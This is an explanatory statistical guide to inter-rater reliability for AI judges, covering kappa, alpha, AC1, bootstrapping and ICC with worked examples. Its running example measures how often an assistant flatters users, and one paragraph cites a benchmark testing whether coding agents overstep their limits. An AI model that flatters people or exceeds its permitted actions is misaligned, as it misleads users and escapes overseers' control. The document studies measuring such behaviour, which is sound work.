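Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, tested Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa on simulated datasets of 100 items from which they had deleted ratings at random. Alpha stayed within 1% of its true value on average even when half the ratings were missing. Fleiss' kappa was little affected when 10% were missing, but was off by about a quarter when half were missing, because it uses only items rated by every rater. With five raters and half the ratings missing, only about three items in 100 are complete.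 Real refusals to rate are rarely as random as the deletions in this simulation.

### Ordered scales

On a yes/no question every disagreement is the same size. On a scale from 1 (no flattery) to 5 (shameless flattery), scores of 4 and 5 are nearly the same verdict, while 1 and 5 are opposites. Ordinary kappa treats both as plain disagreement. *Weighted kappa*, which Cohen added in 1968, gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

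weighted kappa = 1 − average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance

Here three judges score the same ten answers:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Judge C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Judge A matches B on six answers and matches C on six. But A and B never differ by more than one point, while A and C are at opposite ends of the scale on answers 2 and 9. Every judge uses each score exactly twice, so randomly paired scores would match a fifth of the time and differ by 1.6 points on average, with an average squared difference of 4.

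| Penalty for a disagreement | Expected by chance | A and B: observed | A and B: kappa | A and C: observed | A and C: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 (unweighted) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| Points apart (linear) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| Points apart, squared (quadratic) | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 3.4 | 0.15 |

Quadratic weights penalize small differences very little and large ones heavily. For A and B, the same scores give a kappa anywhere from 0.50 to 0.90, depending on the weights. A paper that reports a weighted kappa should therefore state the weights, and the developer should choose them before seeing the ratings.

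A high weighted kappa is also weak evidence of agreement on any yes/no labels the developer later derives from the scores. If the developer counts scores of 3 or more as flattery, A and B agree on all ten answers, and kappa is 1. With a cut-off of 2, they disagree on answers 2 and 3, and kappa falls to 0.38. A developer who publishes yes/no labels should compute agreement on those labels.

Weights can also express how close two categories are when the labels aren't numbers. In one of Artstein and Poesio's examples, two people label utterances as statements, requests for information or checks. Since a check resembles both of the others, a disagreement between a check and either one receives half the full penalty. This weighting raises kappa from 0.801 to 0.816. A similar rule could treat a judge's "ambiguous" verdict as halfway between "compliant" and "non-compliant".

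Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance for any number of raters, using a distance between each pair of labels. For scores with equal steps, the distance is the squared difference, as in quadratic weighting. For scores that have only an order, the distance depends on how many ratings fall between the two scores, so a one-point gap counts for more where ratings are concentrated. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, used this ordinal version for three judges who rated 300 items on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.82, but pairs of judges gave the same score only 59% of the time, though they were within one point 92% of the time. Someone who saw only the alpha might easily overestimate how often the judges gave identical scores.

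### Averaged pairs and the table behind them

With three or more judges, a developer can compute Cohen's kappa for every pair and average the results, or compute one coefficient for the whole panel. Artstein and Poesio prefer the single coefficient. Both methods start from the same observed agreement, because the panel's figure is an average over pairs. They differ in how they correct for chance, but the results are often close. For Zhang and colleagues' three judges, the average of the pairwise kappas is 0.43 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.42.

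Neither number shows how much agreement varies between pairs of models. In the same study, kappa was 0.50 for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and lower for both pairs that included Claude 4 Sonnet (0.44 with Gemini and 0.34 with o3).

Averaging pairwise kappas can make one unusual rater harder to notice. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three human examiners and three models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. One examiner's weighted kappas with the other two were only 0.38 and 0.29, while those two had an alpha of 0.76 between them. Agreement among the models was 1.5 times as high as among the examiners by average pairwise kappa, and 2.1 times as high by panel alpha. The study attributes this gap to averaging, which dilutes the effect of a single outlier. Part of the gap may come from the change of coefficient, though, since weighted kappa, unlike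 alpha, makes some allowance for an examiner who is consistently harsher than the others.

Pairwise kappas can show which judge disagrees most with the others, but not whether that judge is wrong. Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026) could check this in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, because a programming contest had already tested each program their judges rated. Models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek estimated how likely each of 517 programs was to pass. The researchers split each model's estimates at that model's median to get two labels. When the judges had the relevant notes from the programmer's work with AI tools, Fleiss' kappa was 0.435 and the average of the six pairwise kappas was 0.437. The pairwise kappas ranged from 0.35 for Claude and DeepSeek to 0.56 for Gemini and OpenAI's model.

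DeepSeek's model had the lowest average kappa with the others, at 0.39, although the margins of error overlapped. It was also the most accurate, so a developer who dropped the judge that agreed least would have lost the best one. Given one program that passed and one that failed, it rated the passing one higher about 92% of the time, compared with 70% to 82% for the other three.

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (2026) found the opposite when it had AI judges rate replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Kappa was 0.51 between Kimi and Gemini, 0.58 between Kimi and Qwen, and 0.70 between Gemini and Qwen. Kimi also agreed least with the human consensus.

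The table should group the judges by model family, because models from one company may agree for reasons that have little to do with the answers. Suppose the developer adds a fourth judge, D, from the company that made A. The kappa between A and D is 0.80, and every other pair has a kappa of 0.56. The average over the six pairs rises from 0.56 to 0.60, although judges from different companies agree no better than before. Reporting 0.80 within the family and 0.56 across families makes this clear. If a panel has only one judge per company, as in *Lumen-bench*, every pair crosses families and the developer can list them all. Kappa there was 0.83 for the OpenAI and Anthropic judges, 0.78 for Anthropic and Google, and 0.74 for OpenAI and Google.

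### How precise the coefficient is

The 1,000 answers are a sample of what the assistant might write, and another 1,000 would give a somewhat different kappa. A *bootstrap* estimates how much kappa would vary from sample to sample. The developer draws 1,000 answers at random from the dataset, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Each answer keeps all three of its verdicts. The developer computes kappa for this new sample, repeats the process a few thousand times, and discards the lowest 2.5% and highest 2.5% of the results. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

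For the three judges of flattery, the confidence interval for kappa runs from about 0.48 to 0.63. With only 200 answers in the same proportions, it would run from about 0.4 to 0.7. Kappa is less precise here than the number of answers might suggest, because it depends heavily on the few answers that received any yes votes.

Some software computes confidence intervals for Fleiss' kappa with a formula instead of a bootstrap. Zapf and colleagues simulated 81 situations and found that the formula's intervals were usually too narrow, while bootstrap intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Krippendorff's bootstrap procedure for alpha resamples pairs of ratings instead of whole items, and in simulations with 100 items its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Zapf and colleagues recommend resampling whole items for both coefficients.

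Even whole items can be too small a unit to resample. Suppose the developer got the 1,000 answers by sending each of 200 prompts to the assistant five times. If one prompt includes an awful poem, all five answers to it may be hard to judge for the same reason. The developer should then draw 200 prompts with replacement and include all five answers each time a prompt comes up. In the extreme case, where all five answers to a prompt always received the same votes, the dataset would contain only 200 separate pieces of evidence, and the interval would again be about 0.4 to 0.7.

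Bonás and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, with an interval of 0.73 to 0.83 computed by resampling single responses. The 607 responses come from only 108 scenarios, an average of more than five per scenario, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. Amin and colleagues measured how much the choice of resampling unit can matter. They first resampled sets of attempts by one person at one problem, then resampled the 13 problems, keeping all the data for each problem together. The intervals became 1.76 times as wide on average, and two differences in accuracy between judges were no longer clear. Thirteen problems are very few for a bootstrap, so the wider intervals are also rough.

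To compare two kappas from the same answers, for example before and after a change to the rubric, the developer should compute both on every resample and record the difference. Amin and colleagues did this to test the effect of giving the judges the programmer's notes. Fleiss' kappa was 0.37 without the notes (interval 0.30 to 0.44) and 0.44 with them (0.37 to 0.51). The interval for the difference ran from 0.0005 to 0.13, just above zero, even though the two separate intervals overlap. The two kappas tend to rise and fall together across resamples, so their difference varies less than it would if they varied independently.

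None of these intervals includes the uncertainty from the choice of judges. The bootstrap resamples the answers but keeps the same three models, so the developer can't use it to estimate what kappa a different panel would have had.

### Matching the coefficient to the data

The table below is for developers who want to measure reliability. It omits more specialised coefficients such as Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently.

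| Ratings | Judges | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no or unordered categories, complete | Two | Scott's pi, or Cohen's kappa if only these two judges matter |
| Yes/no or unordered categories, complete | Three or more | Fleiss' kappa |
| Yes/no or unordered categories, some missing | Two or more, with at least two ratings per item used | Krippendorff's alpha, nominal |
| Ordered scale, complete | Two | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
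| Ordered scale, complete or some missing | Three or more | Krippendorff's alpha, ordinal |
| Numerical scores with equal steps | Two or more | Krippendorff's alpha, interval |
| Categories that are partly alike | Two or more | Weighted kappa for two judges, or alpha with a distance chosen in advance |

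## When an agreement figure misleads: base rates, ties, repeat runs and thresholds

Judges A and B agree on 920 of the 1,000 answers, but their kappa is only 0.56, because two judges who each say yes to just 100 answers would agree on about 820 by chance. Suppose the developer gives them 1,000 answers from another assistant, which flatters about half the time. Each judge says yes to 500. They both say yes to 460, both say no to 460 and disagree on 80. Raw agreement is still 0.92, but chance agreement drops from 0.82 to 0.5, so kappa rises to (0.92 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.84.

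In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Researchers call this the *kappa paradox* and still dispute whether it is a defect in the coefficient.

### Rare labels

*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* reports that doctors and researchers have long disliked kappa for this reason. Their complaint is partly justified, because kappa can fall even when the judges are just as accurate as before. Suppose each judge mislabels 4% of flattering answers and 4% of honest ones, independently of the other judge. They agree on about 92% of answers whatever the base rate, but kappa is 0.85 if half the answers are flattering, 0.66 if a tenth are, and 0.30 if only 2% are. A developer who treats kappa as a measure of the judges' accuracy would wrongly conclude that they had got much worse.

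However, the labels are worse when flattery is rare. When half the answers are flattering, 4% of a judge's yes labels are wrong. When only 20 answers in 1,000 are flattering, the judge correctly marks about 19 of them but also marks about 39 honest ones, so two thirds of its yes labels are wrong. Kappa depends on how well the judges separate the two kinds of answer in a given dataset, and they do so badly when few answers are flattering. People who use a benchmark rely on its labels, so a low kappa gives them good reason to doubt those labels.

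Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested looking at agreement on positive and negative labels separately, and *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) takes up their suggestion. In the original dataset, A and B gave 200 yes labels in total, and the other judge matched 120 of these, or 60%. For no labels the figure is 96%. In the dataset with equal numbers of yes and no, both figures are 92%. These percentages are easier to interpret than kappa, and they show that agreement in the original dataset is much lower on the yes labels.

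Researchers sometimes attribute a low kappa to the paradox too quickly. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tests whether coding agents overstep their limits, and compares AI judges with human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with the annotators on one type of violation, but −0.01 and −0.02 on two rarer types. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the paradox, because a few disagreements on rare violations can make kappa negative despite high raw agreement. But kappa is negative only when two raters share fewer yes labels than random labelling would produce. If a judge and an annotator each marked 10 items in 1,000 with no overlap, they would agree on 98% of items and kappa would be −0.01. If they each marked 20, again with no overlap, kappa would be −0.02. The published values would fit a judge that found none of the violations people found. With so few violations, the evidence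 is weak either way, and the best remedy is to collect more items that contain them.

Kappa is of little use when nearly every item has the same correct label. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. One of its validation sets consisted mostly of items built to have the same answer, and annotators initially agreed on 49 of 50. If one annotator had given all 50 items the same label and the other had given it to all but one, kappa would have been 0. Leaving out kappa is reasonable there, but the 98% agreement can't show that the annotators would recognise the other kind of item, because the set contains hardly any.

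### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1, an alternative to kappa that uses the same formula with a different chance term. For yes/no labels, chance agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the average share of yes labels. For A and B in the original dataset, that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.90.

In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet argues that kappa corrects for far too much chance. Raters recognise easy cases and guess only on hard ones, but kappa's chance term treats every rating as unrelated to the item. If two judges both say no to a dry answer about tax forms, they probably didn't agree by luck. AC1 is meant to correct only for lucky agreement on the hard cases.

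Nobody knows which cases were hard. Vach and Gerke (2023) explain in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa* that Gwet instead treats an even split between yes and no as a sign of guessing, and assumes that a guessing rater flips a fair coin. For A and B, the formula implies that at least one judge guessed on 36% of the answers. Coin flips on those 360 answers would produce about 180 disagreements, but the judges disagreed only 80 times. In the dataset with equal numbers of yes and no, the formula implies a guess on every answer, although the judges agreed on 92% of them.

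Vach and Gerke's main objection is that 2 × p × (1 − p) is also how often two raters would *disagree* if they labelled independently and both said yes at rate p. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a fixed level of raw agreement, it rises as a label becomes rarer, while kappa falls. It can also be high for judges whose labels are unrelated:

| Yes labels from two judges, 1,000 answers | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 | Agreement on yes |
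|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 each, 460 in common | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 100 each, 60 in common | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 100 each, 10 in common (as by chance) | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| 100 each, none in common | 0.80 | −0.11 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

The last row is Vach and Gerke's example with yes and no reversed. The two judges never mark the same answer as flattery, but AC1 is still 0.76.

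Studies of AI judges often adopt AC1 without mentioning this. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) uses it as the main coefficient and describes 0 as chance-level agreement, which the third row contradicts. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) prefers AC1 because, among groups of documents in which almost every label was the same, AC1 still varied while kappa fell towards zero. But when one label is very rare, AC1's chance term is close to zero and AC1 almost equals raw agreement, so it gives a developer little information beyond the raw figure.

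*Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) also uses AC1 to measure agreement between models that select studies for literature reviews. It separately counts the relevant studies that each model wrongly excluded. That count requires known correct labels, but it directly measures the more serious screening error.

### A judge that gives every answer the same label

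*Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of high raw agreement that carries no useful information. Chatbots answered questions generated from simulated mental-health patients. Three small models, from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, then judged whether each answer advised managing symptoms at home, visiting a medical service, or seeking a specialist or laboratory test. The models' average kappa was 0.118.

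On the specialist-or-test label, every pair of judges agreed on at least 96% of answers. Llama and OLMo agreed on 97.6%, with a kappa of 0.000. OLMo and Qwen agreed slightly less often, on 96.2%, but had a kappa of 0.375.

The published percentages are consistent with a Llama judge that never used the label, an OLMo judge that gave it to about 2.4% of answers and a Qwen judge that gave it to about 3.8%, with OLMo and Qwen both giving it to about 1.2%. A judge that gives every item the same label has a kappa of 0 with any judge whose labels vary, because its labels carry no information about the items. Llama and OLMo would therefore have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of about 0.98.

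For the label covering advice to manage symptoms at home, the figures fit a Llama judge that marked everything yes. Its kappa with each of the other judges was again 0.000, but raw agreement was only 31% with OLMo and 25% with Qwen. Llama was equally uninformative on both labels. Its raw agreement was high on the first label only because the other judges rarely marked it yes, and low on this one only because they usually marked it no while Llama always marked it yes.

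The disagreements also affected the study's conclusions. For one set of answers, OLMo found significantly more recommendations to visit a medical service when the patient's message lacked detail than when it was detailed, while Qwen found significantly fewer. A researcher using only one of these judges could have published a significant result opposite to the other's. These were small models, though, so their low average kappa is weak evidence about panels of stronger models.

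### Ties on MT-Bench

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement and kappa on a much larger scale. They tested 21 judges from nine providers and collected about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. Each judge compared pairs of answers from three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has labels for objective correctness, and RewardBench has pairs in which one answer is marked as better.

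| Benchmark | Comparisons | Raw agreement with the benchmark's labels | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 2,391 | 0.79 to 0.85 | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 0.65 to 0.96 | 0.27 to 0.88 |
| RewardBench | 2,981 | 0.83 to 0.96 | 0.62 to 0.90 |

On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Norman and colleagues warn that a judge with "85% agreement" on the benchmark has a kappa of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels ("first answer", "second answer" and "tie").

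The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. With three equally common labels, 85% agreement gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.78. Even with two labels and chance agreement of 0.5, kappa would be 0.70. They also write that balanced labels raise chance agreement, but for a given number of labels, balance lowers it, as it did in the flattery example.

Ties probably explain most of the rest. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie. Norman and colleagues don't say explicitly whether kappa does too, but it probably includes ties, because they explain it using three labels and kappa without ties would have been near 0.70. Their results for Krippendorff's alpha also suggest this. Kappa exceeds alpha when two raters use the labels at different rates, as they would if people called ties more often than the judges did. On MT-Bench, kappa is higher than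 alpha for all 21 judges, while on the other two benchmarks the coefficients are almost identical for nearly every judge.

A calculation that is not in the paper shows how large the effect could be. Suppose people call a quarter of the comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between first and second. The judge never calls a tie, and matches people on 85% of the comparisons they don't call ties. It then agrees with people on only 64% of all comparisons. Chance agreement is 0.375, so kappa is 0.42. If 19% of the comparisons are ties instead, kappa is 0.48 and alpha is 0.47. The paper reports those values for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose raw agreement was 85.1%, though other mixtures of ties and errors could also produce them.

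The original MT-Bench results show the same drop. On the first question of each conversation, GPT-4's agreement with people fell from 85% to 66% when Zheng and colleagues included ties, counting as a tie any pair on which GPT-4 changed its verdict after they swapped the answers. With chance agreement at one third, 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49. Agreement between people fell from 81% to 63%. The 85% therefore fairly describes how GPT-4 handles pairs with a clear winner, but a developer whose panel will also judge close pairs needs the lower figure.

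In RewardBench, which has no human ties, chance correction accounts for nearly the whole gap between raw agreement and kappa. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched 93.7% of the labels. With chance agreement of one half, that gives a kappa of 0.874, and the reported value is 0.873. The benchmark's standard loading procedure can also create an extreme base-rate problem, because it always puts the better answer first. The correct label is then always "first", and kappa is 0 for every judge. Norman and colleagues had to randomise the order to get meaningful values.

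A judge's kappa on one benchmark was also a poor predictor of its kappa on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Part of the reason is that judges with adjacent ranks on MT-Bench differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average, so tiny differences decided their ranks. The benchmarks also measure different things, and a judge that predicts people's preferences well may be bad at spotting incorrect answers.

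### Repeat runs and position bias

Norman and colleagues also had most of the judges repeat the same comparisons three to five times, with *temperature*, which controls the randomness of a model's replies, set to zero. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge on MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 between its own runs. It also had the strongest *position bias*, a preference for an answer because of where it appears. Its bias score was 0.192, compared with 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro; a score of 0 means no preference. Swapping the two answers changed Qwen's verdict on 19% of MT-Bench comparisons and 37% of JudgeBench comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeat reliability (0.988) with position bias (0.125).

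A judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdicts on every repeat run in the same order, but all its verdicts would reverse if the developer swapped the answers. Position bias can also inflate agreement within a panel. If two judges lean towards the first answer when unsure and see each pair in the same order, they will tend to agree on close pairs because of that order. The usual precaution of showing judges each pair in both orders exposes the bias.

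On the same benchmark, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) found far lower repeat reliability in *Rating Roulette* when they ran three judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. Alpha was 0.27 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.51 for a DeepSeek model and 0.56 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of comparisons. Much of the difference is probably due to random sampling, which they left on, though they also used other models and a smaller set of comparisons.

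A developer can therefore raise repeat reliability by turning sampling off, but this may not improve the labels. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on a second task, in which the judges decided whether summaries were faithful to their source articles. With sampling off, accuracy, averaged over faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 0.2 to 0.7 points lower than in a typical single run. Taking the majority verdict from three runs with sampling on raised it by 1.2 to 2.5 points, probably because some of the random errors averaged out.

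### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers translate kappa into a word. The usual scale comes from a 1977 article by the biostatisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who proposed it while discussing neurologists' diagnoses of patients with multiple sclerosis. They called values from 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the divisions were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. The statistician Douglas Altman later renamed most of these ranges, for example changing "slight" to "poor" and "almost perfect" to "very good". *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* prints both scales and adds that neither helps much with the clinical meaning of an assessment.

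Krippendorff's thresholds of 0.8 and 0.667 began as one research team's working rule. His 1980 textbook on content analysis describes an earlier study of television in which the team reported only variables with reliability above 0.8, and drew only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.8. He suggested that other researchers might adopt these standards. Haldar and Hockenmaier treat 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement. Liu and colleagues use a minimum of 0.60, taken from a 2012 article by Mary McHugh, but note that many texts recommend 0.80.

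None of these thresholds is based on the harm that wrong labels would cause, so passing one doesn't show that a dataset is good enough to use. They also don't account for why coefficients differ. Judges A and B have 92% raw agreement on both sets of answers, but their coefficient is "moderate" on the first and "almost perfect" on the second. The three-judge panel's confidence interval for kappa, 0.48 to 0.63, spans two categories.

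Switching coefficients can improve the verbal description of agreement without changing any labels. For the first set, switching to AC1 changes the description from "moderate" to "almost perfect". *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) applied Landis and Koch's descriptions to AC1 in a study of personality-disorder diagnoses, and Vach and Gerke report that many researchers followed its example. Both Vach and Gerke and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* reject the practice because the scale was designed for kappa.

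How much agreement is enough depends on the decision the labels will support. In the first set of answers, A and B both label the same 6% as flattering, and at least one of them labels 14% as flattering. If the developer only needs to know whether the flattery rate is below 20% by both judges' labels, their disagreements don't matter. If it wants to know whether the assistant flatters more than a rival with a rate of 10%, the disagreements could change the answer.

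A threshold for agreement can't rule out a mistake that the judges share. In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?*, Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) warn that this applies to any raters with the same blind spots. They sorted 46 models into tiers by their alpha with a human reference, but used the tiers only as a first filter. They then examined the errors of the models that passed, and assessed the best 14 on how they handled cases such as discrimination and needs that people expressed indirectly. The models differed in how well they recognised indirect needs and concerns about physical safety, which are among the most important for an aid organisation to catch.

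## Correlations, averaged correlations and agreement on rankings

When judges give scores instead of yes/no labels, developers often report a *correlation*, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Suppose several judges score five answers for flattery from 0 to 10, and one judge gives 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. The table compares four other judges with this one.

| Judge | Scores | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau | Same score as the first judge |
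|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two points higher | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Spreads its scores out | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 of 5 |
| Gives one extreme score | 1, 2, 3, 4, 10 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 |
| Reverses two answers | 3, 2, 4, 5, 6 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 3 of 5 |

To compute *Pearson's r*, the developer converts each score into the number of standard deviations above or below that judge's average, multiplies the two judges' values for each answer, and averages the products. The result runs from −1 to 1. Since each judge's scores are measured from that judge's average, adding two points to all of them doesn't change *r*. The judge that always scores two points higher therefore correlates perfectly with the first judge, even though the two never give the same score. If a score of 5 or more counts as flattery, the first judge labels two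 answers as flattering and the other labels four.

*Spearman's rho* is Pearson's r computed on ranks, so only the order of the answers matters. *Kendall's tau* is the number of pairs of answers that both judges put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. In the last row, the judges order nine of the ten pairs the same way, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. The judge in that row has the lowest rank correlations in the table but gives the same score as the first judge most often.

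Pearson's r also works on yes/no labels coded as 1 and 0. For judges A and B, who each labeled 100 of the 1,000 answers yes, r is 0.56, the same as kappa. In the variant where A labels 130 answers yes and B labels 70, kappa is still 0.56 but r rises to 0.59, because r is not reduced when one judge labels more answers yes than the other.

Real judges can differ by a nearly constant amount. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.895 between DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash on 595 items, but DeepSeek's scores were 0.122 lower on average. Two DeepSeek models had a lower correlation, 0.820, but differed by only 0.004 on average. If we count both the average gap and its variation across items, scores typically differed by about 0.15 in the first pair and 0.12 in the second, so the pair with the higher correlation agreed less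 closely.

In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models score 1,994 answers that three people had also scored against a reference answer. The scores from 36 models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. Only 27 of those models also had a kappa with the individual annotators about as high as the annotators had with each other. The other nine gave scores that rose and fell with people's scores but matched them less often than another person's would.

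### The intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) comes in one form that counts a constant difference between judges as disagreement and another that doesn't. *Robust Permutation Test of Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Assessing Agreement* sets out a common model behind it, in which each score is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the item, an effect of the rater and a residual error. The two forms are:

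consistency ICC = item variance / (item variance + error variance)

absolute-agreement ICC = item variance / (item variance + judge variance + error variance)

For the first judge and the one who always scores two points higher, the item variance is 2.5, the judge variance is 2 and the error variance is 0. The consistency ICC is 1, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 2.5 / 4.5 = 0.56. The consistency ICC is stricter than Pearson's r because it falls when one judge's scores are more spread out than the other's. For the first judge and the one who spreads its scores out, the consistency ICC is 0.80, although r is 1.

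Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend computing both the consistency ICC and the agreement ICC and comparing them. If they are nearly equal, the raters show no systematic difference in level. If the consistency ICC is clearly higher, at least one rater is harsher or more lenient than the others.

Which form matters more depends on how the developer will use the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that consistency is enough for picking the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Similarly, a developer looking for the 50 most flattering answers can tolerate a lenient judge, but publishing the share of answers that score 5 or more requires absolute agreement, unless the panel always includes the same judges and readers understand that the figure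 depends on them.

### Averaging the pairs

Three judges have three pairwise correlations, and papers often report only their average. If the first and second judges correlate at 0.9, the first and third at 0.6, and the second and third at 0.3, the plain average is 0.60.

Some researchers average correlations through *Fisher's z* instead, because the sampling error of r is lopsided near 1 and that of z is much less so. The transformation is z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). It turns 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 into 1.47, 0.69 and 0.31. Their average is 0.82, which converts back to a correlation of 0.68. This is higher than the plain average of 0.6 because the transformation stretches the top of the scale, which gives the 0.9 more influence.

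The third judge's correlations with the other two average only 0.45, compared with 0.75 for the first judge, but neither overall average shows this. A panel whose pairs all correlated at 0.6 would have the same plain average. A paper should therefore print all three correlations. If it gives only the two averages, a large gap between them suggests that the pairs differ widely. When the correlations are close together, such as 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, both methods give 0.60.

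The odd one out may still be the most accurate judge, as in the programming-contest study.

### How reliable the panel's average score is

Averaging the judges' scores partly cancels their separate errors, so the average is more reliable than any one judge's scores. The *Spearman–Brown formula* estimates how much more reliable it is.

Suppose each judge's scores have a variance of 1 and consist of a part common to all the judges plus an error of the judge's own. If any two judges correlate at r, the common part has variance r and each error has variance 1 − r. Averaging k judges leaves the common part unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is the common part's share of the total variance:

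reliability = r / (r + (1 − r) / k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With three judges and an average correlation of 0.6, this is 1.8 / 2.2 = 0.82. If the developer replaced the whole panel with three similar judges, the new averages should correlate with the old ones at about 0.82. Reaching 0.9 would take six judges. The derivation requires the plain average of the correlations. Using the Fisher average of 0.68 instead would raise the result to 0.86.

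The formula assumes that the judges' errors are independent. It treats any mistake they share as part of the common component, and therefore as reliable measurement, which is a serious problem for AI panels.

Readers also need to know whether a figure describes one judge or the whole panel. Ten judges with an average correlation of 0.3 have a panel reliability of 0.81, nearly the same as three judges at 0.6. *Cronbach's alpha*, a common measure of panel reliability, is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. It is the consistency ICC for the average of all the judges, so it rises as a panel grows and ignores whether some judges give higher scores than others.

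### Seven figures from one set of exam grades

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* had three examiners and three models grade the same 15 Thai bar-exam answers. It publishes every score, so readers can compute other measures. The study reports the panel alphas and the averages for Spearman's rho and weighted kappa. The other rows below are calculated from its published scores and coefficients.

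| Measure | Examiners | Models | Models / examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pairwise Pearson's r | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Average pairwise Spearman's rho | 0.52 | 0.73 | 1.4 |
| Average pairwise weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| Consistency ICC, one rater | 0.47 | 0.77 | 1.6 |
| Average pairwise Krippendorff's alpha | 0.44 | 0.77 | 1.8 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC, one rater | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.9 |
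| Krippendorff's alpha for the panel | 0.36 | 0.77 | 2.1 |

The models' figures hardly change from row to row because their average scores were almost the same, between 5.9 and 6.2 out of 10. Two of the examiners averaged 6.3, but the third averaged 4.7. The examiners' agreement therefore looks higher on measures that ignore differences in average score than on measures that include them.

Averaging Krippendorff's alpha over pairs, instead of computing it for the whole panel, lowers the ratio in the table from 2.1 to 1.8. Switching to weighted kappa lowers it further, to 1.5. Cronbach's alpha would have made the examiners look better than any row in the table does, since it is 0.73 for the same grades that give a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36.

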